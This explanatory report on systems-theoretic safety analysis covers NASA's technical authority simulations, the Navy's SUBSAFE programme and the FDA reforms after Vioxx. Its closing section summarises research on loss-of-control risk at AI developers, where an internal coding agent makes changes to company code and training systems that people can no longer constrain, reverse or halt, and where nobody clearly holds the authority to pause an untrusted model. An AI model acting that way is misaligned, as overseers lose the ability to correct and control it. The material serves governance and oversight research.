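The MIT group mapped NASA's plan for the Independent Technical Authority as it stood in March 2005. The map could show who was supposed to decide on waivers, but not whether that person would still be able to refuse one ten years later. NASA had also strengthened its safety organisation after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) wrote that those protections slowly degraded, until the pressures that had contributed to the Challenger accident also contributed to the loss of Columbia. They argued that new policies and job descriptions may lower risk for a time, but are unlikely to last if the organisation's values and the pressures on it stay the same.

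The MIT group built simulations to study how such a decline happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme is a real case for comparison. It has lasted since 1963, and NASA's authority was partly modelled on it.

### How control weakens

Leveson calls this kind of decline a migration towards higher risk. It can happen without anyone deciding to accept more danger. Ontario, for example, closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water. Private companies took over the tests but had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the ministries concerned. The ministries and the managers of the local utility kept their responsibilities but lost the feedback they needed to fulfil them. Contaminated water later made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven, according to *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, the 2007 *ESMD Final Report* by Dulac, Owens and colleagues.

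The group found a similar process behind the loss of Columbia. Each time the shuttle programme met its launch targets, people expected more of it, and the pressure to launch grew. That pressure and budget cuts lowered the priority of safety work. Fixing problems made people complacent, which lowered that priority further. Accidents usually come years after such cuts, so managers took the accident-free years as evidence that the cuts had done no harm, and cut again.

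When Dulac and colleagues turned this account into a simple simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles. They concluded that an organisation should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems highly successful, which is also when managers are least likely to see the need.

### Stocks, flows and loops

The group used system dynamics, a method Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s. It represents a changing situation as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of waivers in force, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock.

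Dulac and colleagues explain the method with a piece of news spreading among 100 people. At first, one person knows it and 99 do not, so there are two stocks. The flow between them is the number of people who learn the news in each unit of time:

rate = (people who know × people who do not know) ÷ 100

The rate starts at about one person, reaches 25 when half the people know, and then falls because fewer people are left to tell. The computer repeatedly moves people from one stock to the other at the current rate, then recalculates the rate.

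Two loops produce this pattern. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more of the same change. As more people learn a piece of news, for example, they tell more people. In a balancing loop, a change sets off something that counteracts it. Each person who hears the news leaves one fewer to tell. Delays make loops harder to manage. Because a ship responds slowly to its rudder, an impatient helmsman may turn the wheel too far and then have to correct the other way.

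A system may look stable until its reinforcing loops overwhelm its balancing loops, which the group calls a tipping point. In one early simulation, NASA could contract out more of its work with little change in risk until it could no longer oversee the contractors' safety work. Risk then rose steeply.

### Two futures for the authority

To study the Independent Technical Authority, the group adapted its simulation of the shuttle programme. The new version had nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, safety staffing and the authority itself. Nobody yet knew how well resourced or influential the authority would be, so the group ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the authority by up to 30 per cent on either side of a baseline. This method is called Monte Carlo analysis.

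The authority's effectiveness and credibility rose at first in all the runs. In more than three quarters of them, both then declined slowly before levelling off, and risk stayed low for a long time. Complacency caused the decline. As the programme succeeded, people began to treat safety as a solved problem, managers moved resources to more urgent work, and safety analyses got worse.

In the remaining runs, a combination of weaknesses, such as too few resources and no power over operational decisions, prevented the authority from having a lasting effect. Past a tipping point, risk rose quickly and accidents became frequent. Managers then gave safety more resources, but the authority had already lost too much credibility to contribute much. Its overwhelmed staff granted many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

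The same people had the same formal responsibilities in the successful runs and the failed ones. The runs differed in resources, influence and other things that a table of responsibilities leaves out.

The share of successful runs depends on the baseline values and the 30 per cent range, both of which the group chose, so it does not mean that the real authority had a 75 per cent chance of success. The dates also mean little, because each run covered 1,000 months, or more than 83 years, and the group inserted an accident near the end.

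The analysis also identified a weakness in the plan. Unlike the warrant holders, the trusted agents also worked on the projects and had no protection from programme budget and schedule pressures. The warrant holders also relied on safety analyses by staff outside the authority. A warrant holder checking a programme manager's data might therefore have to rely on people who were also under pressure to launch.

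### Which warning signs come early enough

The group wanted NASA to notice a decline before it caused an accident. To do that, managers need leading indicators, which change early enough to act on. Lagging indicators change only after risk has risen.

Accumulated waivers were a lagging indicator of risk. In the failed runs, they piled up when risk was already rising fast, because overloaded staff were using them to cope. A manager who waited for the number of waivers to rise would therefore act late.

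The number of waivers can also mislead because people can avoid asking for them. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from the preparations for the first flight after Columbia. Critics had often said that the shuttle programme had too many waivers, so it became reluctant to add more. The team responsible for the external fuel tank put deficiencies in the tank's certification into a "Verification Limitations Document", reasoning that it would then need no waivers. The document recorded the deficiencies, but a count of waivers would have missed them. Crippen and six other members of the group that reviewed NASA's preparations wrote these observations separately from its formal assessments, and they acknowledged the advantage of hindsight.

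Dulac and colleagues thought the number of incidents under investigation was a more promising indicator than waivers. It rose at the same time as risk, so it was not strictly a leading indicator, but it gave an earlier warning. It could also help cause the decline. When incidents increase, the authority's staff first investigate faster, which is a balancing loop. If incidents keep coming, the loop becomes a reinforcing one, in which the staff cut corners, their corrective actions become less effective, and more incidents follow.

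This indicator works only if warrant holders hear about incidents. A low number might mean that little is going wrong or that people have stopped reporting. The group suggested checking the number against NASA's problem-reporting database, but that database had understated the foam strikes before Columbia.

A decline in the authority's credibility might give the earliest warning, but credibility can't be measured directly. The group proposed using records of job applications and staff turnover to track whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers. Employees know which jobs carry prestige, so good engineers may stop applying before the authority makes any visibly bad decisions. The group described all these indicators as tentative and said more work was needed to find out whether they were effective at the real NASA.

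### Simulating Constellation

In 2006 the group began a study of Constellation, NASA's programme to build spacecraft to replace the shuttle and return astronauts to the Moon. The shuttle was already flying, but Constellation's managers would spend years on design. The group interviewed 44 NASA staff, revising its simulation between interviews, and also used budget and workforce data. It then tested six scenarios based on risks that the staff had described.

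| What the group varied | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Reliance on contractors instead of civil servants | Greater reliance on contractors lowered safety |
| Reserves of time, money and staff | Larger reserves shortened development and improved safety |
| Pressure to keep to the schedule, and priority given to safety analyses | Schedule pressure harmed safety and saved little time; priority for safety improved safety and reduced cost |
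| Influence of safety analysts | More influence greatly improved safety, with a small cost in money and time |
| Respected technical leaders in safety posts | Safety improved greatly, with little effect on cost or schedule |
| Changes to requirements | Small changes every year did almost as much harm as large ones every five years |

For the scenario on schedule pressure, the group assumed that managers compare the work completed with the work planned, and apply pressure in proportion to the shortfall:

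pressure = K × (planned fraction complete − actual fraction complete)

K represents how aggressively managers respond to a delay. The group varied it from 0 to 10 and used a similar equation for the pressure to finish safety analyses in time to influence the design.

Schedule pressure immediately makes people work faster. But tired engineers make mistakes, and some of their work has to be redone. Safety analyses also lose priority, so they arrive late or are of poor quality, which leads to more rework and leaves more safety requirements unmet. In the simulation, these effects cancelled nearly all the gain. Aggressively enforcing the schedule changed the completion time by less than two per cent, or under two months in an eight-year programme, and seriously harmed safety.

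In the simulation, giving safety analyses more priority reduced cost because good analyses arrived early enough to prevent rework. Cost also fell when schedule pressure was high and safety had low priority, because development finished a little earlier, though the group noted that the resulting spacecraft would be less safe. A manager who looked only at cost could therefore find some support for hurrying.

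Crippen and colleagues' account of the shuttle's return to flight describes a similar problem. NASA moved the launch date more than ten times, and staff said they would have chosen different technical solutions if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for two years. For example, managers decided not to fit a heater to part of the fuel tank, despite evidence that it might need one, and later had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to install it. This supports the idea that haste causes rework but does not confirm the two per cent figure.

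### What estimated numbers can support

The harm to safety was partly built into the simulation. The group assumed that schedule pressure makes safety analyses later and worse, and it measured the finished spacecraft's safety by the quality of the hazard analyses behind its design, how far engineers had used them, and how many designs fully met their safety requirements. Pressure was therefore bound to reduce safety on this measure. The size of the reduction, and the balance between faster work and rework, depended on the numbers the group supplied.

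Dulac and colleagues said that the safety score did not measure how likely accidents were, so a score twice as high would not mean half as many accidents. Users should compare policies and look for delayed effects and tipping points, without relying much on exact values. Such comparisons can still be wrong if an important assumption is mistaken. For example, the scenario on contractors assumed that civil servants cost less, but some NASA staff who saw the results disagreed because employing civil servants also involves overheads.

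The group's checks on the simulation have a similar limit. In *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues describe testing each part under extreme conditions, writing down what it should do before running it, and showing the results to people who knew the organisation. These checks can expose mistakes and hidden disagreements, but they do not show that the simulation predicts real events, because the experts who judge its behaviour may share the beliefs that went into it. Constellation could not settle whether it does, because the US government cancelled the programme in 2010, before it had carried a crew.

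The simulations are most useful for finding out what would have to be true for a policy to work. A manager who believes that schedule pressure saves time can use one to find out how much rework the pressure could cause and still save time, then measure the rework on an actual project.

### What replaced the authority

NASA soon abandoned the version of the authority that the MIT group had audited. Dulac and colleagues reported that, three years after the Columbia accident, the original design was meeting "policy resistance" in the exploration programme, meaning that side effects or reactions were delaying, diluting or defeating it. Their interviewees said that the balance of power between programme managers and safety staff was still hotly contested.

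The group's 2006 chart of NASA shows no warrant holders. Technical authority now ran through the chief engineers of programmes and projects and the discipline leads at the field centres. Mission directorate heads could not overrule centre directors on technical authority. In March 2007, NASA's rules for managing programmes set out separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters, an arrangement that remained in place after the shuttle was retired.

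NASA had therefore kept the principle of independent technical authority but changed who held it. It is unclear whether this weakened the authority. Before Columbia, the investigators had objected that engineers at the centres depended on programmes for their funding. Returning the authority to the centres could revive that problem unless somebody protected the engineers' independence, and the group's 2006 survey included a question about who should do so. Leveson viewed the overall result favourably, writing in 2011 that moving responsibility for safety standards outside the projects had protected the standards from gradual dilution.

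The change does not confirm the simulation's prediction of collapse. In the failed runs, the authority lost its credibility, and then accidents and waivers multiplied. At NASA, the leadership reorganised the authority. The 200 runs did not include this possibility because they varied the authority's strength but not its form. The shuttle's later record is also inconclusive. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost two crews in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three even if nothing had improved.

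The change also made the MIT group's table of responsibilities out of date within about two years. Dulac and colleagues recommend analysing control structures periodically for this reason. They want an organisation's own engineers and managers to learn to do this, since outside consultants usually leave when a study ends.

### How the Navy has kept SUBSAFE going

In April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme that June. Leveson describes it in her 2011 book as an example of how an organisation can resist migration towards higher risk. SUBSAFE's only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and ensure the crew can recover from flooding. Other programmes cover hazards such as the reactor and the weapons.

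SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety and quality assurance office checks that both comply with SUBSAFE's requirements. NASA's 2005 plan copied the technical authority but did not clearly separate its responsibilities from those of the safety offices.

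When a shipyard replaces a seawater pipe, the work needs formal control because it affects a part that SUBSAFE has certified. The yard must then produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. If the yard has lost the test record for a weld, the weld has no basis for certification, however skilled the welder was. The programme manager cannot avoid this requirement by arguing that failure is unlikely, because SUBSAFE does not accept unverifiable probability estimates.

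NASA's shuttle would still fly if engineers stopped examining foam strikes, but under this SUBSAFE rule, missing evidence stops a submarine's certification, so somebody has to notice the neglect. The Navy also has to maintain each certification throughout the submarine's life.

The submarine programme also audits individual submarines after construction or major maintenance, and the organisations that do the work. Senior managers at headquarters accept audits too, and have to correct the faults that auditors find. Staff attend annual training that includes a film about the Thresher, so that people who joined decades after its loss still learn why the rules exist.

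Leveson attributes the programme's durability to a combination of written requirements, separation of powers, verifiable evidence, continual certification and regular audits. She also stresses that senior managers are willing to refuse when a programme manager asks for a compromise. Without that support, the technical authority could have the same formal powers and still be overruled every time.

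SUBSAFE has still had to recover from a decline. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that Navy reviewers in the mid-1980s had found complacency after years of success, and that people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Crippen and colleagues criticised NASA for the same habit in 2005. The Navy's audits and a senior review exposed the problem before it led to the loss of a submarine, and the Navy tightened the programme.

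The United States lost a submarine to causes other than combat about once every three years between 1915 and 1963, and has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea since. The USS Scorpion sank in 1968, but the Navy had postponed the work needed to certify it. In 2005, the USS San Francisco struck an underwater mountain at speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the submarine returned to port.

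The comparison over time cannot show how much of this is due to SUBSAFE, because submarines, navigation and training also changed after 1963. Leveson's claim about why the programme lasted is even harder to test. She studied one successful programme, and many of its features were introduced together, so nobody can tell which of them are necessary.

Leveson thinks most of SUBSAFE's principles could work in private industry, and notes that private contractors already do much of the Navy's submarine work. She thinks the main difference is in an organisation's basic goals. The Navy can refuse to accept a submarine from a contractor, whereas a company that checks its own product loses revenue if it rejects it.

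The narrow purpose may also be difficult to copy. An inspector can test a weld and trace its records, but NASA's authority had to control poor engineering and management decisions, which have no equivalent test. An organisation could require evidence that a qualified person reviewed a decision and had the necessary data. That would catch a missing review, but not a poor review by a qualified engineer who had become used to approving decisions.

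NASA could have learned more from the Navy than it did. According to Crippen and colleagues, its human spaceflight programmes scarcely considered the Navy's courses on the Thresher and the Scorpion, and did not use Challenger as a case study either. In 2005, programme managers treated ice falling from the fuel tank as potentially critical debris only after NASA's administrator personally intervened. He also delayed the launch so that engineers could fit a heater. An administrator cannot attend every technical review, which is why NASA had meant to give such decisions to people with lasting authority of their own.

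## Vioxx and US drug regulation: judging a proposed redesign

NASA's administrator could overrule everyone below him, and the agency could reorganise its safety work by issuing a new plan. Nobody has that authority over medicines in the United States. Companies develop and test drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them, doctors prescribe them, insurers pay for them and patients take them. An auditor of such a system has to address each recommendation to whoever can carry it out, and changing one part may achieve little if the others adapt to it.

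The painkiller Vioxx turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks. In *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP*, Couturier (2010), one of Leveson's students at MIT, traced how the drug stayed on sale for more than five years and then judged the law that Congress passed in response.

### Five years on the market

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis and acute pain. It seemed less likely than older painkillers to cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, testified to the Senate in November 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in trials before approval, and that those trials showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

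Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients took either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The Vioxx patients had fewer stomach problems but more heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. Kweder explained that patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not have gone without pain relief.

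In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the cardiovascular findings. Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, when a monitoring board halted another Merck trial, this one in patients at risk of colon polyps. After eighteen months of use, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. Couturier gives 27,000 deaths in the United States, but the figure appears to come from an FDA scientist's estimate that counted heart attacks and deaths together. Scudellari's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?* gives 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks among Americans taking the drug, and as many as 55,000 deaths.

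### When refusing a drug is also dangerous

Couturier, Leveson and five others later published a shorter account of the analysis, *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*. It starts from two losses: a treatment harms a patient, or a patient does not get a treatment they need. They point out that in most engineered systems doing nothing is usually safe, since a missile that stays on the ground hurts nobody. But a regulator who refuses a good drug does hurt people, so the analyst can't treat withdrawing the drug as the safe choice whenever there is doubt.

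The paper lists three hazards: the public is exposed to an unsafe drug, people take drugs unsafely, or patients do not get an effective treatment they require. Two of these depend on the word "unsafe", which Leveson and Thomas later advised analysts to keep out of hazards. The paper suggests that a safe drug might mean one with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, but this does not settle how many heart attacks would be acceptable in exchange for fewer stomach bleeds, the question that divided people over Vioxx.

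The requirements are more specific. These are the ones that matter most for Vioxx and the reforms:

- Drugs go through effective and timely safety testing.
- The FDA approves new drugs through a validated and reproducible process.
- Labels give correct information about safety and effectiveness.
- Somebody monitors drugs on the market for adverse events, meaning harm that may be due to the drug.
- If a marketed drug turns out to be unsafe, it leaves the market, or its use is restricted, or doctors and patients get proper information about the risk.
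- People have the information they need to weigh risks against benefits.

Another requirement is that companies have continuing incentives to develop the drugs people need. Without this requirement, an auditor could satisfy most of the list by recommending rules so strict that nobody would bring a new drug to market.

### An owner for every requirement

Unlike the NASA audit, which found duties that nobody was responsible for, Couturier's gap analysis of drug regulation found no obvious gaps, because every requirement had at least one controller responsible for it.

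The problems lay in how the controllers held their responsibilities. The FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all responsible for monitoring adverse events, an overlap that Leveson and colleagues say could let problems go unnoticed. The three were also less independent than they looked. The Pink Sheet (2004), a trade publication, reported that when Merck withdrew Vioxx, its head of research told analysts that the company used the FDA's own database to collect adverse events for all its drugs. The FDA got its reports from doctors and patients who happened to make them. An FDA official said the same day that such data never gave as much certainty as a trial.

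Some controllers had a responsibility without the authority to meet it. The FDA was responsible for accurate labels but had to negotiate the wording with the manufacturer, and it had limited power to make a company study a drug already on sale. The same problem existed inside the agency. The Office of Drug Safety, later renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, monitored the safety of marketed drugs, but only the Office of New Drugs, which had approved them, could act. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the safety office as a consultant to the Office of New Drugs with "no independent decision-making responsibility" (quoted in California Healthline's *FDA Postmarket Rx Safety Surveillance Insufficient, GAO Finds*). Some of the safety office's staff felt that their recommendations fell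 into a black hole.

Both offices appear to have cared about safety. The Office of New Drugs spent 51 per cent of its scientific and technical effort on safety-related work, according to an FDA exercise cited in a National Academies report. But a recall could damage that office's reputation by suggesting that it should not have approved the drug, so it was poorly placed to judge its own past decisions.

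Some of the parties responsible for drug safety had financial conflicts of interest. Vioxx brought Merck $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11 per cent of its revenue. The law required companies to report all adverse events to the FDA, and Leveson and colleagues note that this also gave them a reason to avoid studies that might find any. By 2004, the fees companies paid the FDA to review new drugs supplied more than half the funding of its drug centre. At the time the FDA could spend these fees only on approval work, so none of the money went to its safety office. Some members of the committee that advised the FDA on Vioxx had financial ties to Merck.

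Somebody must decide how strong the evidence that a drug is unsafe has to be before it is withdrawn or given a proper warning. This responsibility is closer to a gap than the phrase "no obvious gaps" suggests. Leveson and colleagues say that neither the 2007 law nor the Institute of Medicine report behind it settled the level of certainty needed for a recall, and they do not propose one. GAO likewise found that the FDA lacked a clear and effective process for such decisions.

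### What the reforms gave to whom

In September 2007, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which adopted most of the 25 recommendations the Institute of Medicine had made after studying drug safety at the FDA's request. Couturier added the Act's changes to his map of the control structure and to diagrams of the pressures on each controller, which resemble the loops in the NASA simulations. He then went through the requirements again and proposed further controls for those that nobody could properly enforce even with the new powers.

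The main changes, with what Leveson and colleagues thought of them, can be set out by requirement.

| Change in 2007 | Requirement it served | Controller | New power or feedback | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over labels | Correct labels | FDA | Can change a label without the company's agreement | The safety office still can't order a change itself |
| Power to require studies after approval | Effective and timely testing | FDA | Can demand a study instead of requesting one | No general duty to compare a drug with its rivals |
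| Linked databases of health records | Monitoring of marketed drugs | FDA, especially its safety office | Can detect harm earlier and more accurately | Some harms take years to appear, and the safety office only advises |
| More company fees for safety work | Monitoring of marketed drugs | FDA | Can hire staff and carry out more studies | The budget for watching companies depends on those companies |
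| Fewer conflict-of-interest waivers for advisers | A sound approval process | FDA and its advisory committees | Can expect less biased advice | Many of the best-qualified experts have ties to industry |
| Closer checks on advertising | Information for weighing risks and benefits | FDA | Can counter some misleading promotion | More work for the staff, and doctors still rely on company material |

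Couturier concluded that most of the changes would have the intended effects, but he was more worried about the change in fees. Congress raised total fees and directed about ten per cent of them to safety work after approval, including $25 million a year for active surveillance. The Institute of Medicine had wanted general taxation to pay for this work. Under the fee system, a safety office that pressed for the recall of a profitable drug would threaten part of its own agency's income. The extra money could therefore improve monitoring while making the agency less willing to act on the results.

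Leveson and colleagues also doubted whether the FDA would have enough staff to use its new powers. The agency had to analyse the new databases, read more detailed reports, check more advertising and approve plans for managing the risks of new drugs. If staff rushed this work, they might find it harder to resist pressure from companies, and overall safety could fall.

Their broadest criticism was that the Act focused on the FDA. Doctors decide who takes a drug, but much of what they knew about new drugs came from the companies' sales staff. The Act did little about this, or about journals publishing articles that company employees had written and outside researchers had signed. Some states and hospitals acted without waiting for Congress. Massachusetts, for example, kept a database of payments to doctors.

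Shareholders eventually forced a change at Merck itself. *Merck to Appoint Drug Safety Monitors to End Suits* (Pharmaceutical Processing World, February 2010) reported a proposed settlement that would require the company to appoint two independent committees and a chief medical officer to monitor the safety of its drugs. An auditor who followed only the legislation would have missed these new controllers.

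### The power to change a label

Label reform is worth tracing from start to finish because Vioxx's label changed while the drug was on sale, so there is some evidence of what a new label achieved.

An auditor would first need to establish whether the FDA lacked the authority to require label changes. In November 2004, Kweder of the FDA told the Senate that the agency had worked "actively and vigorously" with Merck to inform health professionals. Less than four months later, she told another Senate committee that negotiations with manufacturers usually caused no trouble, but that a fight with Merck over the wording for Vioxx had delayed the warning. She said that a stronger power to require changes would help, according to CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power*. The industry's trade association thought the existing powers adequate, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for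 More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change* describes another FDA official contradicting Kweder within two days. An auditor who had relied on the November testimony alone might not have recorded a problem.

The Act gave the FDA the missing control action, which was to change a label without the manufacturer's agreement. That action can be unsafe in each of the four ways that STPA considers:

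1. The FDA does not order a warning that the evidence supports.
2. The FDA orders a warning that the evidence does not support, and patients give up a drug that was helping them.
3. The FDA orders the right warning after the drug has already harmed many people.
4. The FDA keeps a warning in place after better evidence has removed the reason for it.

The new power to order label changes deals with one cause of missing or late warnings, a manufacturer's refusal, but other causes remain. In 2000 the FDA had a trial whose results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. With the new power, it could have ordered a label that described both explanations, but a firm warning needed evidence from a comparison with a placebo. The power over labels therefore depends on the power to require studies, and on somebody at the FDA deciding to require them.

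The safety office might also see the danger while the Office of New Drugs disagreed, and the Act did not let the safety office overrule the Office of New Drugs. Gilhooley (2007), whose law review article was going to press when the Act passed, pointed out that the Act also left the FDA to work out the procedures for requiring tests and warnings. If those procedures allowed a long exchange of objections with the company, much of the old delay could return.

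Finally, the FDA may order the right warning in time, but doctors may go on prescribing as before. Graham (2004) told the Senate that the label change of April 2002 had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed high-dose Vioxx (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Graham was an FDA scientist who had studied the drug's risks using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group. He was not a neutral witness, because he thought the agency should have banned the high dose and was in open dispute with his superiors. He also objected that the FDA had left the information out of the label's "Warnings" section. A more prominent warning might have had more effect.

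The dates give a rough idea of how much the reform could have achieved. Merck announced VIGOR's results in March 2000, the label changed 25 months later, and Vioxx stayed on sale for another 29 months. If the FDA had been able to order the same label at once, it could have removed only the first delay. To shorten the second, the FDA would have needed to find out whether prescribing had changed and be willing to restrict the drug if it hadn't. Doctors would also have needed a source of information other than Merck. Leveson and colleagues recommended new channels, independent of the industry, for telling doctors about risks and benefits.

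### Five kinds of redesign

Different findings call for different remedies. The Vioxx case has an example of each of the main ones.

- **Assign an owner.** This is the remedy for a gap. The FDA could make a named official responsible for setting out how much evidence justifies a recall, and for reviewing that standard.
- **Divide an overlap.** Doctors, companies and the FDA can all go on monitoring adverse events if they agree who does what. For example, doctors could report suspected harm, companies could investigate each report, and the FDA could look for patterns across all the drugs of one type.
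- **Add a feedback channel.** Linked health records let the FDA look for heart attacks among people taking a drug without waiting for a doctor to suspect the connection.
- **Give authority.** The powers over labels and studies matched responsibilities that the FDA already had.
- **Separate conflicting duties.** Leveson and colleagues wanted the safety office to be fully independent of the office that approves drugs, much as SUBSAFE separates technical approval from programme management. Others have proposed taking the development and testing of drugs away from the companies that sell them.

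Some proposals fit none of these because they change what people gain by doing a job well. For example, strict rules on conflicts of interest may leave the FDA short of qualified advisers, so Leveson and colleagues suggested making advising more rewarding, financially or academically.

Any of these remedies can create a new hazard. A fully independent safety office might recall drugs too readily if people blamed it for every death a drug caused but never for deaths the drug would have prevented. At the March 2005 hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Mike Enzi, warned against rules so tight that nobody weighed the risks properly. Making the safety office responsible for patients' access to effective drugs as well could address this, but it would bring back some of the conflict the separation was supposed to remove.

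### Whether the model is too coarse to judge a law

A diagram with a few dozen boxes leaves out nearly everything about American medicine, so it may not help predict what a law will do. Experts reviewed the models individually and in two group sessions, with representatives of drug companies, healthcare providers, the FDA and universities. But Leveson and colleagues could check only parts of the models against numerical data, because much of the data was proprietary, some was unavailable because of the lawsuits over Vioxx, and some did not exist. They therefore used the models qualitatively.

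This limits what they can predict. A qualitative diagram shows whether one thing raises or lowers another, but not by how much. The effect of paying for safety work with company fees, for instance, can be written as

change in safety = (a × extra monitoring) − (b × extra dependence on companies)

The diagram shows that a and b are both positive but not which term is larger, so it cannot show whether the fees make patients safer. Leveson and colleagues are careful to say only that the new pressure could cancel the benefit. Their statement that most of the Act's changes "will produce the intended effects" needs more support than the diagrams can give.

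The published diagram omits pharmacies and treatment guidelines because they played no important part in the Vioxx events. Leaving them out is reasonable for explaining Vioxx, but the Act covers every prescription drug, and with another drug the danger might come from a pharmacist's mistake or an outdated guideline.

The analysts also had the benefit of hindsight. They knew what had happened with Vioxx, had access to the Institute of Medicine's recommendations, and published after the Act had taken effect. Their agreement with much of the Act is therefore weak evidence that analysts can use STAMP to predict a law's effects. They acknowledge that many of the results are not very surprising.

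The objection is much weaker against their findings about who could do what. Nobody needs a value for b to see that the safety office could recommend a recall but not order one, or that the Act left doctors' sources of information largely unchanged. These findings cannot be used to estimate how many lives a change would save, but they identify conditions that a reform must meet to work.

When GAO later followed up on its own recommendations, it found that the power to require studies had become law and that the FDA had begun tracking every significant safety issue with marketed drugs in 2007. In 2009 the FDA abandoned a draft policy on how to make major safety decisions, saying that its process had changed and the draft was no longer relevant. The policy therefore did not clarify how the FDA makes these decisions, which Couturier's analysis had also left unclear.

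The safety office's position changed more gradually. In 2009, FDA staff organising an advisory meeting on a marketed drug had instructions to ask the Office of New Drugs whether the safety office should take part. By 2012, the FDA was telling GAO that the safety office had a prominent role in setting the agenda whenever a safety issue arose. The 2009 instructions support Couturier's concern that the office was weak after the Act, but the later change shows that an office can gain influence without the formal independence he thought it needed.

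The worry about workload was realistic, since the FDA itself expected that monitoring marketed drugs would eventually need about as many people as reviewing new ones. The information available to doctors and patients also remained a problem. In May 2012 an Institute of Medicine committee asked for a single public document on each drug's benefits and risks, updated throughout its time on the market (Pharmaceutical Processing World, 2012), which suggests that the 2007 reforms had not already brought that information together.

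This record of what the FDA adopted shows little about whether patients became safer. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar drugs from before and after 2007, measuring the time from the first strong sign of danger to a new label, and from the new label to a change in prescribing. If only the first interval had shrunk, that would support Couturier's argument that Congress had fixed the regulator but left out the doctors.

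## AI developers: what their published safety frameworks assign and leave unassigned

The MIT group worked from NASA's implementation plan, and Couturier worked from congressional testimony and government audits of the FDA. People outside an AI company have less to work from. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks describing the dangers they test for and the precautions they take, but not a full account of who is responsible for each precaution.

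Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how much an auditor could learn from the public record alone. They found detailed descriptions of many technical controls, but could not tell who was responsible for four important jobs, including pausing a model that the company no longer trusted.

Others had already applied STAMP to AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) proposed STPA as a more systematic form of hazard analysis for frontier developers and discussed how it could fit the governance processes in their safety frameworks. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to classify the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They wrote prompts about AI for each part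 of a simple control loop and tried the result on the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not fully address more complex cases, such as systems with several AI agents or with no single controller. Fillingham, who also worked on that paper, then examined a whole company with Carlucci and two others.

### A developer built from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI coding agent on the company's own software. A coding agent is a model that writes and runs code with limited supervision. This internal use matters because the agent may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and test AI models.

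The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could lose control even if the model did only what its makers expected, just because the people who should stop a harmful change learned of it too late or lacked the authority to act.

Most of the detail in the model of a generic developer comes from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. For example, its executive safety officer closely resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The model also draws on Google DeepMind's safety framework, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act.

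Combining companies in this way can hide gaps in individual companies' frameworks. If one company names an officer for a task and another names nobody, the composite includes the officer and doesn't show the second company's gap. An absence from the composite is more informative, because it should mean that none of the sources names anyone, though this depends on which documents were included and how broadly the task was defined.

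### How STECA records what is missing

An analyst who guesses the missing parts of a control structure may hide the gaps that an audit should find. Carlucci and colleagues therefore used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that Cody Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis, for the governance part of their study.

STECA is for systems that exist only in outline. The analyst starts from a "concept of operations", a document that describes in general terms who will control the system, what each controller may do and what feedback each should receive. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, the responsibilities are adequate for safety, and the controllers coordinate. AI developers publish no such document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the sources.

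They worked in two passes. The first used only company publications and laws in force, which show how the developer is supposed to work. Each control relationship became a row containing a controller, a control action, the process it acts on and the feedback that returns. They marked each element as stated explicitly, stated implicitly or absent, counting it as implicit if something else in the documents presupposes it. If they found no answer to a governance question in the sources, they recorded the absence and did not fill it in. They then derived the requirements that would have to hold for the whole arrangement to make sense.

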